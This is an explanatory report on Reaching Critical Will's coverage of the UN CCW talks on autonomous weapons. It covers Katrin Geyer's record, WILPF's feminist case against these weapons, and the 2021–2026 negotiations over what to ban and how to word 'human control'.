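# Katrin Geyer and Reaching Critical Will's reporting on the UN autonomous weapons talks

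## Katrin Geyer, Reaching Critical Will and the UN talks

Katrin Geyer is a peace and environmental advocate who has done public work for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) since at least 2019. WILPF is a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915. Its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, has reported on the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons since they began in 2014, and it campaigns for a treaty against these weapons.

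An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The definition covers a munition that circles over an area and strikes whatever matches a stored radar signature, but not a remote-controlled drone whose pilot picks each target. The International Committee of the Red Cross writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the people who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit, or when and where.

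### Geyer's public record

The few dated public records of Geyer's work concern subjects other than autonomous weapons. On 18 October 2019 she delivered a joint statement on biological weapons to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2019* (2019) gives her affiliation as WILPF but no job title. Marta Kosmyna spoke the same day for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition against autonomous weapons that includes WILPF.

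By May 2022 Geyer was handling environmental matters. WILPF's *No Peace Without Environmental Justice* (2022), an announcement for a UN environment conference in Stockholm, gives her address for questions about WILPF's environmental work and its plans for that year's climate summit.

The only article with Geyer's byline is a blog post of 15 September 2025, *9 Ways Fossil Fuels Are Tied to Conflict*, which she wrote with Mitzi Jonelle Tan of the campaign for a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty. Tan and Geyer (2025) argue that oil and gas revenue pays for wars and that armies burn a great deal of fuel. They say military activity produces at least 5.5 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, compared with about 2.5 per cent for civil aviation, and object that states may leave military emissions out of their national climate reporting. In a passage marked as her own, Geyer says she works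 in international advocacy and watches public money drain into record military budgets. The article opposes militarism, as WILPF's disarmament work does, but does not mention autonomous weapons.

No known piece on autonomous weapons carries Geyer's name. The programme's editorials on the talks are credited to others, chiefly Ray Acheson and Laura Varella, so their arguments cannot safely be attributed to her.

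There is also no good reason to describe Geyer as current disarmament staff. In April 2026, the team list in WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation* had three people on it: Acheson as programme director, Emma Bjertén as programme manager and Varella as programme associate. Geyer most likely moved from disarmament to environmental work between late 2019 and early 2022, but the exact date and her position after September 2025 are unclear.

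### The convention and its rule of consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Its restrictions on particular weapons are in separate protocols, so states could add a protocol on autonomous weapons without reopening the rest. In an early explainer, WILPF said many people thought the CCW was a suitable forum because of this flexibility, but it also wanted other bodies, including those concerned with human rights, to take up the subject.

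The states parties meet every year and set the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where the detailed discussion happens. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, any state party may take part in the GGE, and other states and international organisations may attend. Campaigners also attend and speak. The GGE can only make recommendations. The states parties have the power to open negotiations on a new protocol, above all at the Review Conference, a higher-level meeting held about every five years. The sixth Review Conference met in December 2021. In August 2026 the ICRC said the seventh would take place that November.

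All of these bodies work by consensus, which in the CCW means that a decision passes only if no state party objects. A single objection can block a treaty, and it can also affect smaller matters such as scheduling. Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, reports that Russia single-handedly cut the GGE's meeting time for 2019 to seven days, after which the chair tried to make up the loss with informal consultations in May, June and August. The rule still applies despite many rounds of complaint, and the United Nations (2026) agenda for the group's 2026 sessions lists the task as formulating elements of an instrument "by consensus".

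Autonomous weapons reached the UN in 2013, when the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions warned the Human Rights Council about them. Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* of May 2025 recounts that the CCW parties decided, also in 2013, to hold an informal meeting of experts. It ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 in Geneva. Global Governance Spotlight, a German policy series, noted at the time that only precursors of autonomous weapons existed. By August 2026 the ICRC was calling autonomous weapons a reality.

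Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016. The parties then agreed to set up the GGE, which first met in November 2017, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a page from the digital policy observatory Digital Watch. The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. The CCW parties endorsed the set later that year, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The principles are nonbinding and affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies to these weapons.

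The group continued its talks until the Sixth Review Conference, which ended without agreement on new rules. In its notice *Geneva: no agreement in talks on regulating killer robots*, Amnesty International UK, a member of the campaigning coalition, blamed opposition from Russia and the United States. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, another member, had told Euronews (*A threat to humanity*, 2021) that the CCW had made "very little progress" since 2014. He also pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which groups of willing states negotiated outside the UN.

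### Reporter and campaigner

Reaching Critical Will has followed disarmament diplomacy since 1999, well before the talks on autonomous weapons began. According to WILPF, it has covered the meetings of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 2000 and the First Committee since 2002. It works in much the same way at each forum, attending meetings, taking notes, publishing quickly and archiving the documents. For the First Committee, it compiles and edits a newsletter with contributions from several organisations. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor 2018* (2018) describes the newsletter's purpose as making the committee's work more transparent and accessible. Autonomous weapons are one of many topics covered. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023) gives them their own section in the issue of 14 October 2023, between chemical weapons and cyber operations.

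The CCW Report is the equivalent for Geneva. In *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*, the programme says it produces a daily report at each meeting, alongside statements, events and work with other campaigners. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2019) includes seven issues dated between 25 March and 22 August, and the GGE had seven formal days that year. Issues open with an editorial, which also appears as a web page, and the full edition is a PDF. The first issue for the new GGE, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017), followed its editorial with an appeal from AI experts for a prohibition and a notice of new reports from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation.

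The newsletter's writing is fast-paced and partly aimed at diplomats at the talks. In a March 2019 headline, it called on the "insignificant states" to please stand up, which would make little sense if no diplomats were reading. For people who were not in Geneva, the newsletter shows who took which position, which official documents tend to obscure.

It is also a campaign publication. WILPF, which wants autonomous weapons prohibited for feminist and anti-militarist reasons, says it joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at its founding and that Reaching Critical Will served on the steering committee for many years. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in April 2013 and seeks a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. It reported more than 60 member organisations in 2018 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018) and over 270 in more than 70 countries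 in October 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Acheson has also written campaign material, including *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* (Acheson, 2020), a 14-page introduction then in its third edition.

WILPF has been open about its double role as advocate and reporter. Before the expert meeting of April 2016, WILPF (2016) announced that the programme would advocate a preventive ban in Geneva and also report on and analyse the meeting. In 2018 WILPF addressed the GGE in its own name. The coalition's staff also write for the newsletter. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had delivered the Campaign's statement to the GGE in April 2018, wrote the opening editorial for the August 2019 session, *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots*. In it, Wareham (2019) complained that the CCW was aiming too low and going too slowly "for our Campaign". The 2017 masthead lists WILPF's seat on the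 steering group and includes a disclaimer that the views in the publication are not necessarily those of WILPF or the Campaign. This gives readers fair notice, but the disclaimer creates little distance when the editor works for WILPF and the guest writer works for the Campaign.

Despite this, the CCW Report is probably reliable on who said what in the room, because delegates read it and could complain the next morning if it misreported their statements. That check does not cover the choice of what to lead with or the explanations of why governments took the positions they did.

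### Two accounts of August 2019

The GGE session of 20 and 21 August 2019 ended at 03:08 on 22 August, and Acheson's editorial is dated the same day.

In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, Acheson (2019) focuses on the omission of the phrase "human control" from the final report. Acheson writes that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to it, would accept only "consideration of the human element", and got their way. Acheson adds that the report also omits human rights and human dignity, and that a passage warning that biased data could amplify gender and racial bias was removed.

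The official record consists of the report the group agreed on and an addendum from the chair. The addendum, the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), sets out the discussion "from the Chair's point of view" and covers points beyond the agreed conclusions. It opens by stressing the views the group had come to share. When it describes disagreements, it refers to "some delegations" without naming them. A reader who wants to know which governments resisted human control therefore needs an account by Acheson or someone else who was there.

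Acheson also describes incidents that a chair's summary would be unlikely to include. When Russia wanted changes in every paragraph of the draft conclusions, the secretariat or chair put the text on a screen and tracked the edits. When Ireland and South Africa asked why the language on biased data had been removed, although nobody had objected to it, they got no real answer. Acheson takes this as evidence of a bias towards military powers. Two incidents are weak evidence for a general claim, but they are specific enough that other people in the room could have disputed them.

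Acheson also reports that late in the night the American delegation said it would be open to discussing human control in future, which helps the other side.

Acheson's claim that human control came out of the draft early and never returned is less well supported. On 20 August, the first day of a two-day session, the Campaign welcomed a new reference to it in the latest draft recommendations, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019). The phrase was evidently still under discussion then. The statement does support the larger point that the phrase was included and later removed, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same coalition.

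Acheson and Digital Watch differ more in their judgment of the outcome than in the facts they report. Acheson finds no sense in the report that the process is going anywhere. Digital Watch's outside summary, *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019), presents the same outcome as progress on substance: the group reaffirmed its principles, including the need to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and added one on human-machine interaction. Acheson mentions the new principle but not the older one on responsibility, which is relevant to readers worried about the loss of "human control". Digital Watch also reports that the group reached no agreement on policy options. Readers who judge the session against the goal of a treaty will side with Acheson, though those who compare it with the year before may not.

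The editorial is weakest on motive. Acheson states flatly that the objecting governments opposed human control because they were already investing in weapons with less of it, and quotes the Campaign, WILPF's own coalition, as the authority. Some outside evidence, such as a British call that month for proposals on autonomous military systems, makes this explanation plausible but does not exclude others, for instance that some governments thought the term too vague to put into an agreed text. Acheson is more convincing in contrasting France's objection with a statement that year by the French armed forces minister that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine beyond human control.

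Acheson counts 29 states in favour of a prohibition after Jordan joined them, but gives no count for the claim that the "vast majority" of governments supported meaningful human control, campaigners' preferred standard for how far people must understand and direct a weapon's use of force. According to the Campaign's statement of 20 August, more than a dozen states raised the matter that day.

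## The feminist and abolitionist case against autonomous weapons

Geyer's only visible link to autonomous weapons is a November 2018 photograph in Acheson's *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots*. It shows Geyer with Sylvie Ndongmo of WILPF Cameroon, and the caption lists Geyer under WILPF's disarmament programme. The photographer worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so Geyer was probably campaigning on the issue by then. The case below is WILPF's, and Acheson wrote most of it.

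The case is feminist because it examines how ideas about men and women shape the choice of targets, and abolitionist because it calls for an end to the weapons and the militarism that produces them. Two papers from October 2020 set its direction. According to the summary in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2020), one treats the weapons as a product of patriarchy, a social order in which men hold power over others, and the other connects the weapons to gender-based violence.

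### Turning people into data

An autonomous weapon that targets people needs software that matches sensor readings to a description, such as a pattern of body heat, a shape or a face. The software can do this without understanding that the match is a person. WILPF holds that only a being that understands this may decide to kill. On this argument, killing someone with an autonomous weapon wrongs them even if they are an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully attack.

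Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gives a legal version in Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* of May 2025. Human rights law grants every person inherent worth, and Docherty argues that a machine cannot understand or respect that worth because it is not alive. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, adds that killing calls for "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. Acheson thinks no amount of data could give AI this ability. (The paper answered a UN request about military AI other than autonomous weapons, but it is WILPF's fullest statement of the argument.)

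The argument from dignity is weakest in claiming that killing without attention to the individual is always a violation. A gunner who shells a map reference usually knows nothing about the people there, so by this standard a great deal of ordinary warfare is a violation too. WILPF can accept that conclusion because it opposes all war, but most of the governments it lobbies cannot.

A more modest version of the case would require only that an identifiable person decide on each attack and answer for it. Docherty argues that courts would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, and that civil claims against programmers also face obstacles. Governments are more likely to accept this version because armies say they already meet the requirement.

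### From sensor to strike

WILPF argues that bias in autonomous weapons poses two dangers. The first is that software may make more mistakes about some people than about others. Facial recognition, for instance, does worse on darker skin, partly because the standard test sets consist mostly of lighter-skinned and male faces. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that a biased weapon could misidentify women as non-human objects or civilian men as combatants. The second danger, which WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) points out, is that a government could deliberately program a weapon to target people by race, gender or sexual orientation.

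A category such as "military-age man" could get into a weapon without anyone writing a rule about sex. In a hypothetical case, an army wants a drone to find and attack militants in a district with no further human decision.

1. Cameras and intercepted phones supply the raw data: body size, gait, movements, contacts.
2. Engineers train software on past cases labelled "militant" or "civilian". If earlier casualty reports counted every dead adult man as a militant, the labels carry that assumption, and the software learns to treat a man's build as evidence.
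3. The software turns these patterns into a target profile, perhaps an adult male body, a long object in the hands and repeated visits to a watched house. Anyone who scores above a set threshold is a target.
4. Before firing, the system checks for civilians nearby. If it recognises only women and children as civilians, a group of men passes the check.
5. The drone strikes. The army records the dead men as militants, and the record goes into the next round of training.

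Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 adult men live in the district and 20 are militants. The profile catches 90 per cent of the militants and wrongly matches only 5 per cent of the other men. It will mark 18 militants and 49 civilians, so civilians will make up nearly three-quarters of its targets. Yet if the army counts every dead man as a militant, it will record no mistakes.

The closest real precedent is the "signature strike", a drone attack on people whose behaviour fits a pattern but whose identity the attacker does not know. Acheson says such strikes caused thousands of civilian casualties, and that gender plays a part at the same stages, in choosing the target, approving the attack and counting the dead. How far armies worked this way is less certain. *Sex and drone strikes*, a 2014 paper by the weapons-policy group Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will, found only "some indications"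 that the United States treated being male as a sign of militancy, and criticised the secrecy that made the standards hard to know.

WILPF's more recent evidence comes from Gaza. Acheson's 2025 paper relies on an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and "Where's Daddy?", which tracked them. According to the investigation, humans checked only whether the target was male, which one source said took about 20 seconds. Such a check can catch women marked by mistake, but not civilian men.

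If the reporting is right, this strongly supports the worry about sex as a category. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because Lavender produced lists and people still approved the attacks. WILPF was also careless with the details at first, misnaming the tracking system "Go Daddy" in its 2024 submission.

### The August 2021 dispute over bias

A passage on biased data had been dropped from the GGE's 2019 report. In August 2021 the chair raised the issue again in his draft recommendations, which said that data sets can "perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias", and that this affects compliance with international law.

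Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, lists thirteen states in support: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland and Venezuela. The ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also backed it. Seven other delegations, including New Zealand and Sierra Leone, had raised the same concern a week earlier.

India, Russia and the United States opposed the paragraph. By Acheson's account, they said there was too little information and the group needed to discuss the matter further. India also argued that data sets programmed "correctly" could "remove any biases". Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom said that data bias might be a concern in some circumstances but needed more study, and that the text should reflect this.

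Palestine then asked whether the states waiting for more studies would impose a moratorium on developing the weapons until the studies were finished. Acheson records no answer, and none of these states offered to pause development. It was a good question, because a government that really thinks the risk is unknown has a reason to wait.

India's claim is partly right. Engineers can measure whether software makes more errors about one group than another, and can often narrow the gap. The facial recognition research Acheson cites came from such testing. But such a test needs correct answers to compare the software's output against. Photographs of faces come with reliable labels, while "militant" is a judgment, often made from a distance by the army that wants to attack. In the drone example above, a test against the army's own records would have given the system a perfect score. India's remark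 is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about missing information, since correct programming can only remove a bias that exists.

Acheson calls the whole pattern "denialism", but that is too strong a word for the seven states that asked for changes, because they accepted that there might be a problem. The objections might also look stronger in the delegations' own words.

### Cheaper wars, and who is on the receiving end

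WILPF also argues that autonomous weapons will make war more common. A government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, so it faces less opposition at home and will use force when it would otherwise have held back. Some AI researchers share this concern. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, write that machine learning already allows weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, so governments can wage war with fewer casualties among their own soldiers and therefore less political opposition.

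The mechanism is plausible, but it also applies to body armour, long-range missiles and piloted drones. Protecting one's own soldiers is also a real benefit, though WILPF tends to mention it only as a reason militaries want autonomous weapons. To support its argument, WILPF would need evidence that earlier technologies of this kind led to more or longer wars. It cites armed drones but gives no figures on how often states would have used force without them.

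By the same reasoning, if one side can attack without risk and the other has nothing comparable, the danger moves to the second side's population. In WILPF's 2018 statement to the GGE, its African sections, which had just met in Accra, predicted that their countries would become testing grounds for autonomous weapons, as they had for armed drones. WILPF expects richer states to use the weapons against poorer ones, and the rich to use them against the poor at home.

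That forecast has held up only in part. Laura Varella's May 2025 editorial describes one development that fits it, a factory planned by the American company Anduril that could eventually produce tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year. But Varella also mentions companies in South Korea and Türkiye and a US partnership with India on maritime drones, so the makers are no longer just a few Western powers. In August 2026 the ICRC described the weapons as "spreading fast". If they become cheap, poorer states and armed groups will have them too, which would make the pattern less one-sided but hardly safer for civilians.

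### Police, borders and the idea of a real man

WILPF's submission predicts that autonomous weapons will spread beyond battlefields and that police forces will use them to break up protests. Docherty explains that this would be hard to do lawfully because police must try non-violent means first, and a machine cannot talk to someone to calm a situation down. The mere threat of such a machine could also keep people at home. Training and testing the AI would probably require mass surveillance, which Docherty considers a violation of privacy even before the weapons are used.

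WILPF (2024) told a conference in Austria that autonomous weapons are part of a pursuit of "full spectrum dominance", the idea that a state can watch and control individuals anywhere at any time. WILPF's evidence is mostly about software that predicts crime, recognises faces or screens migrants. This software is in use and does sort people. Police forces could plausibly connect it to weapons that fire on their own, but whether they will is a guess.

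The argument about masculinity is less clear. WILPF says that many societies link manhood to the willingness to fight, and that armies train empathy out of recruits. It argues that a weapon with no empathy would complete this process. It also argues that treating all adult men as likely fighters reinforces the idea that men are violent and women need protection, which makes men easier to kill and keeps women out of political power. WILPF counts targeting men for being men as gender-based violence, even when the attacker has no hostility to men and uses sex only as a proxy for being a militant.

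The claim about shortcuts is specific, and investigators could check it against targeting rules and casualty records. The broader cultural effect could be the opposite of the one claimed, because soldiers may lose some of their prestige if machines do the fighting.

WILPF also rejects the argument that robots are better than soldiers because they do not rape, replying that a commander could program a robot to do so. This reply addresses sexual violence that commanders order, but not rapes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, which a machine would presumably not commit.

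### Can a weapon save lives?

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that machines will aim more accurately, decide faster and never take revenge. The United States submitted a paper to the GGE in 2018 on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) noted with some alarm. They argue that if a machine kills fewer civilians than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier would, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

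Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics define these weapons too broadly and misunderstand the law when they say the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The principle of distinction, as Wood quotes it, requires combatants not to make civilians the object of attack. On that wording, the duty falls on people. A commander might meet it by using an autonomous weapon only where there are no civilians, for example against warships on the open sea, even if the weapon cannot recognize a civilian.

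In *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, Acheson (2021) responds first by questioning governments' motives, arguing that governments worried about civilians would stop using explosive weapons in populated areas and stop selling arms to war zones. This may well show that the governments are insincere, but they could still build weapons that kill fewer bystanders.

The record of drones is a better reply. Their supporters also promised precision, and the missiles often did hit what operators aimed at, but operators aimed at the wrong people. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an academic article on systematic killing, similarly objects that the moral case for autonomous weapons rests on an idealised picture of how they would work in real wars. Still, neither argument settles whether the weapons would do more harm than what an army would have done instead, which is the comparison that matters.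 A drone strike that kills ten civilians is a crime or a disaster, but an artillery barrage on the same village might have killed fifty.

WILPF accepts that humans are biased and break laws, but argues that AI amplifies human bias and that a machine will never hesitate, show mercy or refuse an order. The evidence for amplification comes largely from image generators, which are very different from targeting systems. The argument about refusal is stronger, because one soldier among many may balk at a massacre, whereas a thousand copies of the same program will all do the same thing. But a machine also cannot disobey a lawful order to spare prisoners, as a soldier might. Which effect is larger depends on whether commanders or soldiers are the main source of atrocities, and that varies from war to war.

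Acheson's most sweeping claim is that "weapons cannot save lives" and only policies that prevent their use can. This is wrong as a general statement. Acheson's own guide mentions Iron Dome, the Israeli system that destroys short-range rockets in flight, and an interceptor that stops a rocket above a town saves the people below. The claim works better as a warning about priorities, because money and diplomatic effort spent on making weapons more humane cannot go toward preventing wars.

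The case becomes abolitionist when its demands extend beyond autonomous weapons. The 2020 guide called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. By May 2025, *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* (Acheson, 2025) was also calling for a ban on all military and police use of AI, because "governance is insufficient" against the profits and power at stake. WILPF's submission also asks engineers to refuse the work and pension funds to refuse the investment. It calls for dismantling "the structures of state violence as a whole", which few governments that support a treaty would endorse.

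### If the weapon were accurate and unbiased

If an autonomous weapon attacked only people an army may lawfully attack, with very few mistakes and the same error rate for every group, the arguments from faulty facial recognition, skewed training data and unpredictable software would fail. The complaint about military-age men would also fail, provided someone outside the army had confirmed that the dead were fighters.

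The danger of deliberate persecution would remain, and probably grow, if the weapons became more accurate, because a government that wanted to kill members of an ethnic group would find an accurate weapon more useful than an inaccurate one. The concerns about policing and surveillance would also remain, since better targeting usually requires more data about more people. The argument about inequality would still hold too, though it applies equally to fighter jets and is really an objection to how military power is distributed.

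The dignity argument is the one that does not depend on how accurate the weapon is. Anyone who believes that a machine may not decide to kill a person will object to a perfect machine as much as to a bad one, but someone who does not share that belief will want to know how many people the machine would spare.

The argument that autonomous weapons make wars easier to wage also still holds, and it bears directly on the number of civilian deaths. A weapon with a clean record is easier to justify to voters and allies. If it halves the civilian deaths in each strike but leads a government to carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

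## What to ban: the dispute in the Geneva talks, 2021 to 2026

By 2021 the states in the GGE agreed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed on whether to prohibit anything that this law allows. Acheson and Varella were among those who covered the dispute for the CCW Report.

### How much to ban

In July 2021 Acheson argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons outright. Any rule that allows some of them has to define how much human control is enough, and governments that want the weapons will push for a looser definition. Acheson doubts that states can keep to any limit once they start handing tasks to machines. A complete ban sets no threshold for governments to weaken, but it would cover weapons that few governments would give up, such as defences that shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Acheson's bare minimum is a ban on autonomous weapons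 that target people.

Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and many states prefer a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. It takes into account that the same weapon can be fairly safe in one place and dangerous in another. A munition that homes in on a warship's radar threatens few civilians on the open sea but many in a busy port. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people and weapons with unpredictable effects, and Stop Killer Robots has a similar list. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration. It told the GGE in September 2026 that people must control a weapon's effects in each attack, but that the law does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly.

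However, governments that support "two tiers" disagree widely about what the first tier should ban. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a version whose first tier covers only weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. Using those weapons is already illegal, so a government can support this version without giving up anything it now considers lawful.

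The United States, Russia, India, Israel and some others think existing law is enough, or that only extreme systems need a ban. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whatever the technology, and it binds the people who use the weapon. In their view, a new rule that repeats this would add little, and a stricter one could outlaw useful weapons. Singapore gave the best example, recorded in the United Nations' machine-made transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An air defence system may have only seconds to react, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel added that people can exercise judgment earlier, when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it.

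These governments set out different aims at a preparatory meeting a week later, also transcribed by machine in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. India warned against stigmatising the technology and asked for more time to deliberate. The United States wanted the group to explain in more detail how existing rules apply.

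The weakness of this position is that existing law does not clearly settle how much a commander must know in advance about what the weapon will hit. If each state decides this for itself, other governments will struggle to show that a state decided wrongly.

In 2021, France proposed dividing the weapons into "fully" and "partially" autonomous ones. According to Acheson, France would prohibit the first group, which consisted of weapons that operate with no human interaction and weapons that other autonomous machines might build. It would allow the second group and regulate some of it. Suppose an army sends a drone into a valley to find and destroy tanks. The drone would presumably count as partially autonomous because people chose the valley, the time and the type of target, even though nobody chose the tank it hits. The French ban would have restricted armies very little, because few commanders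 would want a weapon they could not direct.

### The landmine precedent

The case for banning weapons that target people draws on the law on landmines. Anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines can work in much the same way, with a sensor that sets off the explosive when something comes close enough or presses hard enough. But as Article 36 pointed out at the 2021 consultations, a CCW protocol puts them in separate categories according to what they are meant to hit. Acheson sums up the law as prohibiting anti-personnel mines and regulating anti-vehicle mines. The outright prohibition is in a separate 1997 treaty.

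If the precedent were applied to autonomous weapons, a weapon's legality would depend on its target profile. A weapon that searches for the shape of a tank would be legal, subject to limits, even though the crew would probably die, but one that searches for a human body would be illegal, however good its software. This test is simpler than measuring autonomy, although a person on a motorcycle would still be a hard case.

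The comparison with landmines is imperfect because supporters of autonomous weapons hope that better sensors will tell a soldier from a child. A mine cannot, which is a large part of why most states banned mines. Article 36 replied that armies might instead change their idea of a combatant to fit what the sensors can recognise. That fear is reasonable, given that some have counted "military-age men" as combatants. The 1997 mine ban treaty is also a mixed political precedent, because the United States, Russia, China and India never joined it.

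The GGE's draft of December 2025 did not include a ban on targeting people. The ICRC (2026) asked for one again in a working paper for the group's last session. Docherty also wanted a ban, but told delegates on 1 September that it could wait for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This was probably tactically sensible, since a new demand could have blocked the whole text. On 3 December, the ICRC raised the issue again in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), calling a specific ban on these weapons urgent.

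### From stalemate to a new mandate

The GGE's task in 2021 was to agree on recommendations for the Review Conference that December. Russia refused to hold meetings unless they were fully in person, so the chair had to begin with informal online consultations in the summer. Acheson complained at the time that most participants seemed to assume states would build the weapons, and were discussing only how to limit the damage or how to keep restrictions to a minimum.

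Formal sessions followed between August and December. The chair, Ambassador Pecsteen of Belgium, drafted a report with a two-tier structure and proposed that a new group "negotiate an instrument" in 2022. The group removed this content on the last day, 8 December. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) names the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia among the states that blocked it. The final report contained no recommendation on a future mandate.

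The group met for a total of ten days in March and July 2022 (United Nations, 2022). In its report, the group listed the options, from a treaty to no further legal measures, without choosing between them.

The group made more progress in May 2023. Fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and Kazakhstan, submitted a draft protocol that Bruun and colleagues cite as an example of the demand for meaningful human control. The group did not adopt the draft, but its report concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and that they should limit targets, duration and area when necessary. The agreed text therefore included elements of the two-tier approach, although the prohibition restated existing law.

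That November the CCW states gave the group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are parts of the instrument, such as definitions or prohibitions. "Without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, so states that opposed a treaty could take part without committing to one while its supporters started drafting its contents.

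### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) has five parts, which delegates call boxes.

Box I describes the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the word "identify" included, partly because without it the description might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already involves identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the scope. The chair had removed "identify" from an earlier version but restored it in December. He also added that a weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of its target, which means the tank-hunting drone would be covered.

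States had a similar argument about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, but most states would have dropped it. Bruun and colleagues trace the compromise to an ICRC suggestion. The word stays, but a weapon is still covered even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects.

Box II restates existing law, including the rule that legal duties fall on states and people, not on machines.

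Box III prohibits states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. States also may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Most of this repeats existing law. Under a further paragraph, states may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

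The same box covers human control. A person must assess the legal obligations, and commanders should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to disable itself.

Box IV covers precautions before and during use. States should review whether a new weapon is legal, test it realistically, train its operators and reduce bias in its data. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Box V, controls should be understandable, instructions should be clear, and there should be an investigation when something goes wrong.

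The CCW Report's coverage of the draft was mixed. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports that most observers at an online meeting in January thought the draft was a good basis for negotiations. But some objected that legal reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. Some also saw a loophole in the exception for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions but, as one participant pointed out, had left out that treaty's reporting duties.

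By March the tone was more impatient. Varella (2026) worried in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the search for agreement was pulling the group away from its purpose, and quoted Belgium's warning against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Her worry proved justified at the September session.

### How "human control" changed

The United States and others had kept "human control" out of the GGE's report in 2019. The chair tried to get past that dispute with the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". "Control" refers to limiting what the weapon does, and "judgment" to a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful. "Context-appropriate" means that the level of supervision can vary, since a ship's defences at sea may need less than a drone over a town.

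| Date | Wording | Role in the text |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | States may not use a weapon that operates without it |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Needed" to comply with international law |
| March 2026 | "good faith human judgement and care" | US proposal, which many delegations opposed |
| September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Required to comply with the law, in the adopted report |

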